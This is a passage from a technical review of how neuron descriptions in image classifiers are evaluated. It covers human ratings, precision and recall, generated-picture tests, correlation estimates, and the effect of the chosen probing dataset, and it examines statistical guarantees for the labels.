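These figures exclude responses in which a worker picked a description as best without giving it the highest or joint highest rating. The researchers kept 1,744 of 2,400 responses for the ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for the ResNet-18. The filter is fairly weak, since someone clicking at random would pass it 36% of the time. But random answers pull all four methods towards the same average, so any that remain will have narrowed the gaps between the methods rather than created them.

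Describe-and-Dissect leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.48 on the ResNet-50, with standard errors below 0.03, so chance cannot explain the difference. The choice of images gives more reason to doubt the result. The workers saw the images with the highest mean activation, and Describe-and-Dissect selects its own images the same way. CLIP-Dissect also uses the mean, but MILAN's human annotations come from images chosen by maximum activation. For example, if a neuron responds to red, MILAN may have correctly described ladybirds while the workers were looking at pink skies. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that showing the images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

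The images also had no highlighting. A worker who sees ten dogs cannot tell that the neuron is active only on their collars, and will probably prefer "dogs" to "collars". This puts MILAN and Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because both describe the active region. Bai and colleagues themselves advise taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

Ratings from different studies are not comparable either. The full version of Describe-and-Dissect scored 4.15 here but 3.97 in the study of its selection step, on the same network and the same scale. This 0.18-point difference is larger than the 0.13 points the selection step added.

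### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Even with perfect raters, ten top images are too little evidence. Take an invented filter that detects blue, with eight pictures in the probing dataset and three possible labels:

| Picture | Activation | Fits "underwater scene" | Fits "blue" | Fits "colourful picture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reef | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Diver | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
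| Shark | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue door | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Blue car | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Red barn | 0 | no | no | yes |
| Sunflowers | 0 | no | no | yes |
| Black-and-white portrait | 0 | no | no | no |

If raters see only the top three pictures, all three labels fit every picture and get full marks. The other five rows show that "underwater scene" is too narrow, because it misses the door and the car, and that "colourful picture" is too broad, because it also covers the barn and the sunflowers.

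Two standard measures separate these errors. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Over all eight pictures, "underwater scene" has a recall of 3/5 and a precision of 1, while "colourful picture" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 5/7. Only "blue" scores 1 on both. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that rating top images measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations.

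Each error corresponds to one way of confusing local and global concepts. A global description of a neuron that detects something local tends to be too narrow. For example, describing a neuron that detects blue as detecting underwater scenes misses the many other places where blue appears. A local description of a neuron that depends on its surroundings tends to be too broad. "Grass" fits every top image of the neuron that responds to grass near animals, but it also fits lawns and football pitches, where the neuron is inactive. Raters would need to see blue things on dry land to expose the first error and grass without animals to expose the second.

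### Descriptions written by people

Another way to test a method is to compare its descriptions with ones that people wrote. Hernandez and colleagues collected such descriptions to train and evaluate MILAN, with three annotators per neuron. Bai and colleagues used them for 103 neurons in four layers of a ResNet-152, choosing only neurons for which at least two of the three annotations were similar. They also tried giving every neuron the same label, "depictions":

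| Description | CLIP | mpnet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| One annotator compared with another | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

A label with no information about any neuron scores higher on average than all three methods, although Describe-and-Dissect scores higher than the label in layer 4, barely on CLIP similarity and clearly on BERTScore. The order of the three methods reverses between CLIP and mpnet, so which method ranks first depends on the measure.

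The bottom row helps explain this. On mpnet, two people's descriptions of the same neuron are less similar to each other than the word "depictions" is to them. If three people describe different aspects of the same pictures, a vague word can be fairly close to all three descriptions. For example, three vectors at right angles to one another have a cosine similarity of zero, but the vector midway between them has a similarity of 0.58 to each. The comparison therefore favors vagueness, which MILAN's second ranking should correct.

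Bai and colleagues conclude that the annotations are too noisy to serve as correct answers. Oikarinen and colleagues object more generally that the comparison assumes each neuron has one correct description. A polysemantic neuron may have several good descriptions, and a neuron that detects an unusual pattern may have none. More annotators would reduce the noise but not solve this problem. At the least, every such comparison should include a constant label, used for every neuron, so that readers can see how much of a score requires no knowledge of the neuron.

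### Pictures generated from the description

*CoSy*, by Laura Kopf and colleagues, tests a description by turning it into pictures and measuring how the neuron responds to them, rather than by comparing texts. Stable Diffusion XL generates the pictures, typically 50, from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the method records the neuron's mean activation on each image. Finally, it compares the activations for the two sets.

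One score is AUC, the measure from LINE's comparison with Describe-and-Dissect, for which chance would give 0.5. The other is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on control photographs) / standard deviation on control photographs

Suppose the neuron's activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2 on four control photographs, and 1.5 and 3 on two generated pictures. The generated picture activates the neuron more than the control in seven of the eight pairings, so the AUC is 0.875. The mean activation is 2.25 for the generated pictures and 1 for the controls, and the controls' standard deviation is 0.82, which gives a MAD of 1.5. If the stronger generated picture's activation were 30 instead of 3, the AUC would stay the same but the MAD would rise to 18. AUC measures how reliably the generated pictures activate the neuron more than the controls do. MAD also reflects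 the size of the difference, so one extreme value can change it greatly.

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on 50 output neurons in each of four networks. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three methods on 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50:

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.96 | 4.62 |
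| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 4.98 |
| MILAN | 0.44 | −0.08 |

From a labelled dataset, INVERT picks the label or logical combination of labels that best separates strong from weak activations by AUC, so it has an advantage on the first score. Surprisingly, MILAN's descriptions did no better than random ones, although people rated MILAN's descriptions 3.21 out of 5. This is partly due to the image generator, because MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", and it is unclear what a realistic close-up of "nothing" should show.

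If the generator draws the wrong thing, the description is scored on the wrong pictures. A neuron that detects cranes on building sites would get a low score for the correct label "crane" if the generator drew the bird. Kopf and colleagues argue that trouble with abstract phrases is partly due to the quality of the descriptions, which should be understandable. That is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", which anyone could point to in a photograph. People or a vision–language model could check whether the pictures match the description before scoring, which would at least separate wrong descriptions from badly drawn ones.

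The prompt can also favour local or global descriptions. When Kopf and colleagues compared generated pictures with real photographs, asking for a close-up worked best for ImageNet's objects, while a plain "photo of" worked best for the scenes of Places365, so they changed the prompt to suit each dataset. But one network can have neurons for both objects and scenes, and a close-up of "underwater scene" may show a single fish. Choosing the prompt for each description would be safer.

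In a ResNet-18, the scores fell towards the early layers for all methods tested, more clearly on MAD than on AUC. This may be because the descriptions are worse there or because the generator is worse at drawing edges and textures than dogs and cars, and CoSy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Generated pictures reveal some labels that are too broad. Most pictures of "grass" would show lawns without animals, so the neuron for grass near animals would respond weakly. Generated pictures rarely reveal that a label is too narrow, because a neuron that detects underwater scenes, blue doors and cars would still respond strongly to pictures of an "underwater scene". SAND and SIEVE count how many generated pictures activate a neuron strongly, which is a form of precision, so their results also rarely show that a label is too narrow.

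### Checking the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues used these two errors to test the measures. They start with a neuron, a concept that fits it, and labels marking the images that contain the concept. In the missing-labels test, they remove a random half of these labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add the label to random other images until twice as many images have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases.

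They applied the tests to 18 measures, using real neurons from vision and language models and idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons in every test. These are the results on real neurons for some of the measures in this section:

| Measure | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels |
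|---|---|---|
| Recall, as in ratings of top images | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, in the form that CoSy uses | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five measures pass: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Network Dissection uses one of these, so its poor results elsewhere are probably due more to its limited list of concepts than to how it scores them.

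Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 from each class. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 50 images of one class, and someone removes the label from 25 of them. Intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. AUC compares each of the 25 images still labelled with all 49,975 others, and only 25 of those activate the neuron just as strongly. If each tie counts as half a win, AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975. The mean activation difference barely changes for a similar reason.

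Generated pictures make this hard to avoid. CoSy treats only the generated pictures as examples of the concept, even though some control photographs probably contain it too, so its labels are incomplete from the start. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a measure that ignores missing labels is actually convenient here, because it does not punish a description for those photographs. The price is that it cannot detect narrow descriptions. They suggest measuring precision with generated pictures and recall with human ratings, then combining them in an F1-score:

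F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With the precision and recall from the eight pictures above, this gives 0.75 for "underwater scene", 0.83 for "colourful picture" and 1 for "blue". Recall has to be measured over all the activating pictures, because the top three alone would again give every label a recall of 1.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues added a harder one. They took neurons with a known function, such as output neurons, paired each with correct and incorrect concepts, and checked whether each measure ranked the correct pairs first. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0, correlation scored highest at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, while intersection over union scored 0.814 and recall 0.672. Correlation is also the safer choice because adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations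 can change cosine similarity considerably. The comparison depends largely on neurons whose function has a name, so it has the same limitation as testing descriptions on output neurons.

### Judging images across the activation range

Calculating the correlation requires knowing, for every image, whether the description fits it. Having human raters check one description against 50,000 images would cost about $600. *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026) introduces a way to estimate the correlation from 180 images.

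Choosing them at random would not work for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 will contain 0.18 of them on average, so usually none. The method therefore uses SigLIP, the model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well the description fits each image. The probability of choosing an image x is

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

where p(x) is the same for every image. The term q_SigLIP(x) is proportional to the size of the product of two numbers: how far the neuron's activation on the image is from its average, and how far SigLIP's estimate is from its own average. Images with a strong activation and a good fit are the most likely to be chosen, but the sample can also include images where the description fits and the neuron is inactive. The uniform part gives every image some chance.

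The method corrects for this uneven sampling by weighting each image by p(x)/q(x), so an image that was ten times as likely to be sampled as under random choice counts one tenth as much. On average, the estimated correlation stays close to the value for the full dataset, and the method needs about a thirteenth as many images as random sampling.

Raters see 15 images at a time and select those that contain the concept. In a trial with known answers, they were wrong about 23% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts because false positives can outnumber the real examples. Three people judge each image, and Bayes' rule turns their answers into a probability that the concept is present. Suppose the probability before anyone answers is 5%, and two of the three raters say yes. Then

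P = 0.05 · 0.77² · 0.23 / (0.05 · 0.77² · 0.23 + 0.95 · 0.23² · 0.77) = 0.15

A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Three yeses raise the probability to 0.66. The starting probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives a starting probability of 0.5, two yeses raise it to 0.77. Together, the sampling and the new way of combining answers reduce the cost about fortyfold, to $2.16 per description.

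The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. These are the average correlations for layer 4 of the ResNet-50:

| Method | SigLIP alone | Raters, starting from SigLIP | Raters, same starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 |
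| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 |

Network Dissection and MILAN scored 0.124 and 0.092 with SigLIP alone, too low to be included in the human study. The linear explanations method ranks first in every column, even when limited to one concept. It is the only one of the five methods that fits its description to the whole range of activations. It also chooses concepts with SigLIP, which helps most in the first two columns. In the last column, its lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

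Describe-and-Dissect is behind CLIP-Dissect in the first two columns and level with it in the last, without the large lead it had when people rated top images. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gives two possible reasons. Methods based on language models rely mainly on the strongest activations, so their descriptions can be too specific. Their descriptions also vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

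The two human studies are compatible, because a phrase can describe the top ten images very well and still predict little about the other 49,990. But the comparison was not entirely fair to Describe-and-Dissect, because the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B to save money. They expected no loss of quality but did not test the replacement on these neurons. The study also covers only late layers, so it provides no evidence about early layers, where crops should matter most.

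All the correlations are low, but a low correlation can come from either a bad description or a neuron that no short phrase describes well. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, raise this problem for language models, where tests of descriptions are also used to judge how interpretable the features are. Comparing several methods on the same neurons avoids part of the problem, because the difficult neurons are the same for every method, but it cannot show how much better the best possible description would be.

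### Using descriptions to find a neuron

A more practical test is whether descriptions help someone find a useful neuron. Bai and colleagues described all the neurons in layer 4 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then looked for neurons that could recognise classes from other datasets. For each class, they took the neuron whose description was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation separated images of that class from the rest. With Describe-and-Dissect, the average AUC was 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.74 on CIFAR-100 and 0.71 on the scene dataset Places365, compared with 0.59, 0.65 and 0.65 with MILAN.

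*Beyond Top Activations* repeated this test with more methods. Linear explanations did best, scoring 0.79, 0.75 and 0.73 on the three datasets. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.76, 0.73 and 0.73, and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.69. The methods rank in broadly the same order as they do by correlation, which is some evidence that the correlation measures something useful. However, the test uses only the neurons whose descriptions are closest to a class name, so it leaves out correct descriptions such as "diagonal edges" and most of the wrong ones.

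## How much a description depends on the choices made

The tests in the previous section score descriptions that each method produced with one set of choices. With a different pooling rule, captioning model or probing dataset, the same method might have described the same neuron differently. The captioning model is only a tool, so if replacing it changes the description, at least one of the two versions is probably wrong or incomplete. But the pooling rule and probing dataset help define what is being described, so changing either can produce a different description that is also correct.

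### Pooling and the region threshold

The neuron that responds to red may get the label "pink skies" under mean pooling and "ladybirds" under maximum pooling, but "red" fits the top images under both rules. Running a method with both rules and looking for what the descriptions share would be an easy check.

Bai and colleagues don't report how many descriptions change with the pooling rule. The rule also affects tests of the descriptions. *CoSy* always uses the mean activation, so if a method ranks images by their maximum activation, CoSy scores its descriptions against a different quantity from the one they describe.

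Srinivas and colleagues built SAND's masks with a region threshold of 0.10, then tried 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20 on 50 neurons from each of two layers of a ResNet-50. In layer 4, 86–88% of the neurons kept exactly the same label, compared with 76–78% in layer 1. They attribute the difference to the finer spatial detail in layer 1, where the shape of the mask matters more, but ten percentage points is only five neurons out of 50.

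The labels that changed had an average similarity of about 0.82 to 0.87 to the labels they replaced. This follows from the reported averages of 0.967 to 0.980, which include the unchanged labels at a similarity of 1. Many of the new labels are probably near-synonyms of the old ones, since there were 190,000 phrases to choose from.

Describe-and-Dissect has no such constant to vary, because Otsu's method sets a threshold for each map. The user still chooses how many crops to take from an image and how much they may overlap, but Bai and colleagues did not test the effect of either choice.

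### Replacing the models

Bai and colleagues used two captioning models, BLIP and its successor BLIP-2, to describe 50 neurons in each of four layers of a ResNet-50. The average CLIP similarity between the two descriptions of a neuron was 0.870, ranging from 0.848 in layer 2 to 0.891 in layer 4. They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to the choice of captioner.

That is probably right on average, since 0.870 is above the paper's 0.81 threshold for near-duplicate labels. But some labels could still have changed a lot. If half the neurons kept the same wording and the other half had a similarity of 0.74, the average would also be 0.87. There is also no baseline from two runs with BLIP. GPT-3.5's answers vary between runs, so those runs would not match perfectly either, and some of the difference may have nothing to do with BLIP-2.

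The comparison of language models on 26 output neurons is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5's CLIP similarity was suspiciously low there. The table gives the other two measures of similarity to the correct class names, with GPT-3.5's results for all 1,000 output neurons in the last column:

| Measure | GPT-3.5, 26 neurons | GPT-4 Turbo, 26 neurons | LLaMA 2, 26 neurons | GPT-3.5, all neurons |
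|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 0.140 | 0.451 | 0.473 | 0.459 |
| BERTScore | 0.817 | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.829 |

Bai and colleagues say the other models improve results on every measure, but LLaMA 2 has the lowest BERTScore. The improvement on mpnet looks so large only because GPT-3.5 scored 0.140, far below its 0.459 on the full set.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with only 26 neurons. If the similarities were spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1, 0.140 would still be more than three standard errors below the average. The neurons don't seem unusually difficult either, because GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 did about as well on them as GPT-3.5 did on all 1,000. Something may have gone wrong in the GPT-3.5 run. If we use GPT-3.5's result on the full set instead, the three language models are about equally good.

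LINE's AUC fell slightly when FLUX.1 replaced Stable Diffusion XL as its image generator, but Zaigrajew and colleagues found that its correlation on real photographs stayed about the same. The drop in AUC therefore seems to come from the AUC test, which itself uses Stable Diffusion XL. The two generators may still have led to different labels despite the similar scores.

Repeating a run with the same models can also change the result. Bai and colleagues examined Tile2Vec, a network for aerial images based on a ResNet-18, and removed neurons whose labels were not similar to those of any other neuron. This rule removed 58.98% of the neurons in layer 4 in one experiment and 50.78% in another, so the decision changed for at least 8% of the layer's neurons. The researchers attribute such differences to slight variation in GPT's wording.

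### The probing dataset

The choice of images seems to matter more than the choice of models. Oikarinen and Weng described the output neurons of one ResNet-50 with CLIP-Dissect, using the 1,000 class names as the word list each time and changing only the probing dataset:

| Probing dataset | Correct class name |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation images | 95.0% |
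| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4% |

Adding Broden to ImageNet did not worsen the results, presumably because the best examples of each class still came from ImageNet. When those examples were missing, the method had to infer the class from the closest examples available.

Errors in describing output neurons are easy to see because there is a correct answer, but for hidden neurons, two datasets can give different labels that both look convincing. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal, another labelled collection. Both times, 123 neurons passed the cut-off of 0.04, and 69 of these received very different labels (the paper's main text gives 60). Seven neurons labelled "pool table" with ADE20K were labelled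 "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "tv monitor" with Pascal.

The neurons might be polysemantic, in which case both labels could be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same images. But a low score can also mean that the dataset has few examples of the concept or uses another name for it. ADE20K uses "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal uses "bus" and "airplane", which is probably why "bus" and "airplane" score 0.0 on ADE20K for these neurons. So more than seven may respond to both concepts. Others may detect something that neither label names. For example, the neuron labelled "pool table" and "tv monitor" might respond to framed rectangles.

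The two datasets differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Pascal's bedroom images are often close views of a person or animal asleep on a bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues also retrained the network's last layer on each dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained version matched them on 75.7% of ADE20K's images but only 63.7% of Pascal's, which suggests that ADE20K is closer to the training data. They recommend choosing a probing dataset that resembles the training data as closely as possible.

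### Fishing labels in a satellite classifier

Bai and colleagues' satellite classifier shows what can happen otherwise. Its probing dataset combined satellite images with ImageNet's validation set and Broden. As the first section described, removing the 41.65% of layer 4 neurons with fishing labels, about 850 of 2,048, did not change the classifier's accuracy. Removing the 29.74% with labels for pink or purple reduced it from 95.26% to 24.33%, and accuracy on six of the ten classes, including forest and residential areas, fell to zero.

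Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task. They call pink and purple spurious, meaning that the network relies on these colours even though they seem unrelated to land cover.

The labels may instead reflect the everyday photographs. A neuron's top images can all come from ImageNet even if the neuron also responds, less strongly, to satellite images. Its label then describes the photographs, and the neuron may detect something quite different in satellite images. A neuron labelled "purple" might respond to a texture that is common in forests seen from above. The experiment shows that the network depends on these neurons, but not that it depends on them because they detect purple.

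Removing nearly a third of a layer may also greatly reduce accuracy, whatever the labels are. In a related experiment on Tile2Vec, Bai and colleagues removed a random 23.44% of the first layer without retraining the classifier, and accuracy fell from 71.63% to 45.0%. The satellite experiment needs the same control, with a random 29.74% of layer 4 removed.

The fishing result is also strange because the accuracy stayed exactly the same in all ten classes. This suggests that the neurons are almost completely inactive on satellite images. Some may be inactive on every image. All images would then tie for the highest activation, and the software might return the first ones on its list. ImageNet's first category is the tench, and many of its pictures show an angler holding the fish. If ImageNet came first in the combined dataset, hundreds of inactive neurons could have received the same tench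 pictures and therefore the same label. This is a guess, but counting the images that activate each neuron would settle it.

Probing the network with satellite images alone would show which labels still apply. Bai and colleagues defend generated pictures by arguing that a description should hold for all inputs, not just the kind the network was trained on. That is reasonable for finding out what a filter computes, but Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice is better for finding out what the classifier relies on when it sorts satellite images. In either case, recording which dataset each top image came from would let readers see when a label is based entirely on everyday photographs.

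### When the best label on a sample is the best in general

Even a suitable probing dataset is only a sample, so a word may rank first because the sample happens to favour it rather than because it fits the neuron. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply statistical learning theory to this problem. Searching for a human concept that matches a neuron on a sample is like searching for a network that matches human labels on a sample, so similar bounds on the error apply.

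The simplest case measures accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active and the concept present, or the neuron inactive and the concept absent. Let M be the number of concepts on the list, n the number of images and δ the accepted risk of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's accuracy on the sample is within

r = √(log(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its accuracy in general. The winner's score may be too high by r and the truly best concept's score too low by r, so the winner is at most 2r worse than the best.

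With 50,000 images, 20,000 words and a 5% risk, 2r is 0.023. Ten times as many words would raise it only to 0.025, because the number of words appears inside a logarithm. With 500 images instead of 50,000, 2r would be 0.23.

Accuracy is not very informative for rare concepts. If a neuron is active on 50 of 50,000 images, a label that fits no image has an accuracy of 0.999, so a margin of 0.023 cannot rule it out. Intersection over union would give that label a score of zero, but it counts only the images that activate the neuron or contain the concept. With 100 such images, the margin 2r rises to 0.52. For AUC, with the concept in 50 of the 50,000 images, the margin is 0.74. These are worst-case limits and typical errors are smaller, but the guarantee excludes very little when a concept is rare.

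The formulas also don't cover the scores of the two methods that Yan and colleagues test. Network Dissection counts pixels, and neighbouring pixels in a picture are not independent. CLIP-Dissect's soft-WPMI is a sum of logarithms with no fixed range, but Yan and colleagues assume a score between 0 and 1. For WPMI, a simpler version of that score, they could only measure the error in experiments. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes about four times as many images.

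"In general" here means over the source from which the images were randomly drawn. The result does not cover a move from ADE20K to Pascal, or from photographs to satellite images. The best-scoring concept may also be wrong. If cartons nearly always appear with cats in that source, a neuron that detects cartons can be labelled "cat", and more images will only make that label more certain.

### Resampling the probing dataset

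Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to find out how easily a label changes. They draw images at random from the probing dataset, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. Some images therefore appear several times and others not at all. They make 100 such sets and run the method on each. Then they collect the labels, most frequent first, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

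Suppose the carton neuron is labelled "carton" in 61 runs, "box" in 27, "cat" in 8 and "parcel" in 4. The first three labels cover 96 runs, so the result is the set "carton", "box" and "cat". The set is more informative than "carton" alone because it shows which alternatives were close.

On a ResNet-50, the most frequent label appeared in 79.2% of runs for Network Dissection and 66.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Covering 90% of the runs took an average of 2.08 labels for Network Dissection and 3.11 for CLIP-Dissect. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses information about where the neuron is active. But on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, CLIP-Dissect was more stable, with its most frequent label appearing in 53.7% of runs, compared with 27.8% for Network Dissection. A stable method can still be inaccurate, since one that labelled every neuron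 "depictions" would be perfectly stable.

Resampling takes little compute for CLIP-Dissect because the activations and CLIP vectors need computing only once. Running 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time with a list of 1,198 concepts and more than doubled it with 20,000 words.

Yan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. This requires that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin Δ. The earlier bound then limits p, the chance that a single run picks the wrong label. For accuracy,

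p = 2M·exp(−nΔ²/2)

With 50,000 images and 20,000 words, an error is almost impossible if the margin is 0.03. At a margin of 0.02, the bound on the probability of error is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Near-synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" will rarely differ by even 0.02.

The last step, from one run to 100, has two problems, the first of which is in the formula. The set can miss the right concept only if at least 95 runs are wrong, but the printed limit is the probability that at most four are wrong. When p is 0.1, this limit is only 0.02, although 95 errors in 100 independent runs would be practically impossible. The limit also falls as the set grows, though a larger set should be safer. The version at the end of the proof also swaps p and 1 − p, which gives a value near zero for a reliable method.

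The second problem is more serious, because the proof treats the runs as independent although they all draw on the same images. If every carton in the probing dataset has a cat in it, all 100 runs may return "cat". The 95% therefore measures how much the resamples agree, not the probability that the set contains the right concept.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee for circuits, which are groups of network components that together carry out a task. It also repeats the search on random subsets of the data, and it discards components whose role changes from run to run. The resulting circuit is guaranteed to stay the same when up to a certain number of examples change. A similar guarantee for neuron descriptions could show that a few odd photographs did not decide the label, but it would not cover replacing the whole dataset.

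### Free-text descriptions and crops

The guarantees assume a fixed list of concepts, whereas Describe-and-Dissect generates its own. The number of possible phrases is not the main obstacle, because 2r depends on the logarithm of that number. GPT-3.5 may use up to five words, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 3 × 10²¹ such phrases, but this only doubles 2r for accuracy, from 0.023 to 0.046.

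Describe-and-Dissect does not search these phrases for the one with the best score, so the bound could show that a description's score is about right but could not rule out another phrase scoring much better. The bound also requires a judgement of whether each phrase fits each image. A model such as SigLIP could supply this, but the bound would not account for SigLIP's mistakes.

A simpler approach is to write the five candidates using half the images and score them on the other half. With 25,000 images in the second half, the highest-scoring candidate's accuracy would be at most 0.021 below that of the most accurate candidate, with a 5% risk that this bound fails. The guarantee is modest because all five candidates may be poor, but it requires no list.

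Resampling free text is harder because "blue-themed scenes" and "blue-themed imagery" would count as different labels unless someone first grouped the descriptions by meaning. Some of the variation would come from GPT-3.5 rather than from the images. Repeating the method 100 times at 38.8 seconds per run would take over an hour for each neuron.

Crops break the assumption that the images are independent draws. A harbour photograph and three crops from it amount to a single piece of evidence, and the method made those crops because the neuron responded to those regions. The bootstrap can handle this dependence by resampling only the original photographs and repeating the cropping each time, so that a photograph and its crops are included or left out together.

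For the bound, one could crop every photograph by the same rule and assign it the highest mean activation among the whole image and its crops. Each photograph would then count once, and the theory would apply to this new value. The description would have to fit whichever gave the highest value, the photograph or one of its crops. This would take more computation, because the network would have to process crops of all 50,000 photographs for every neuron instead of crops from only the top few.
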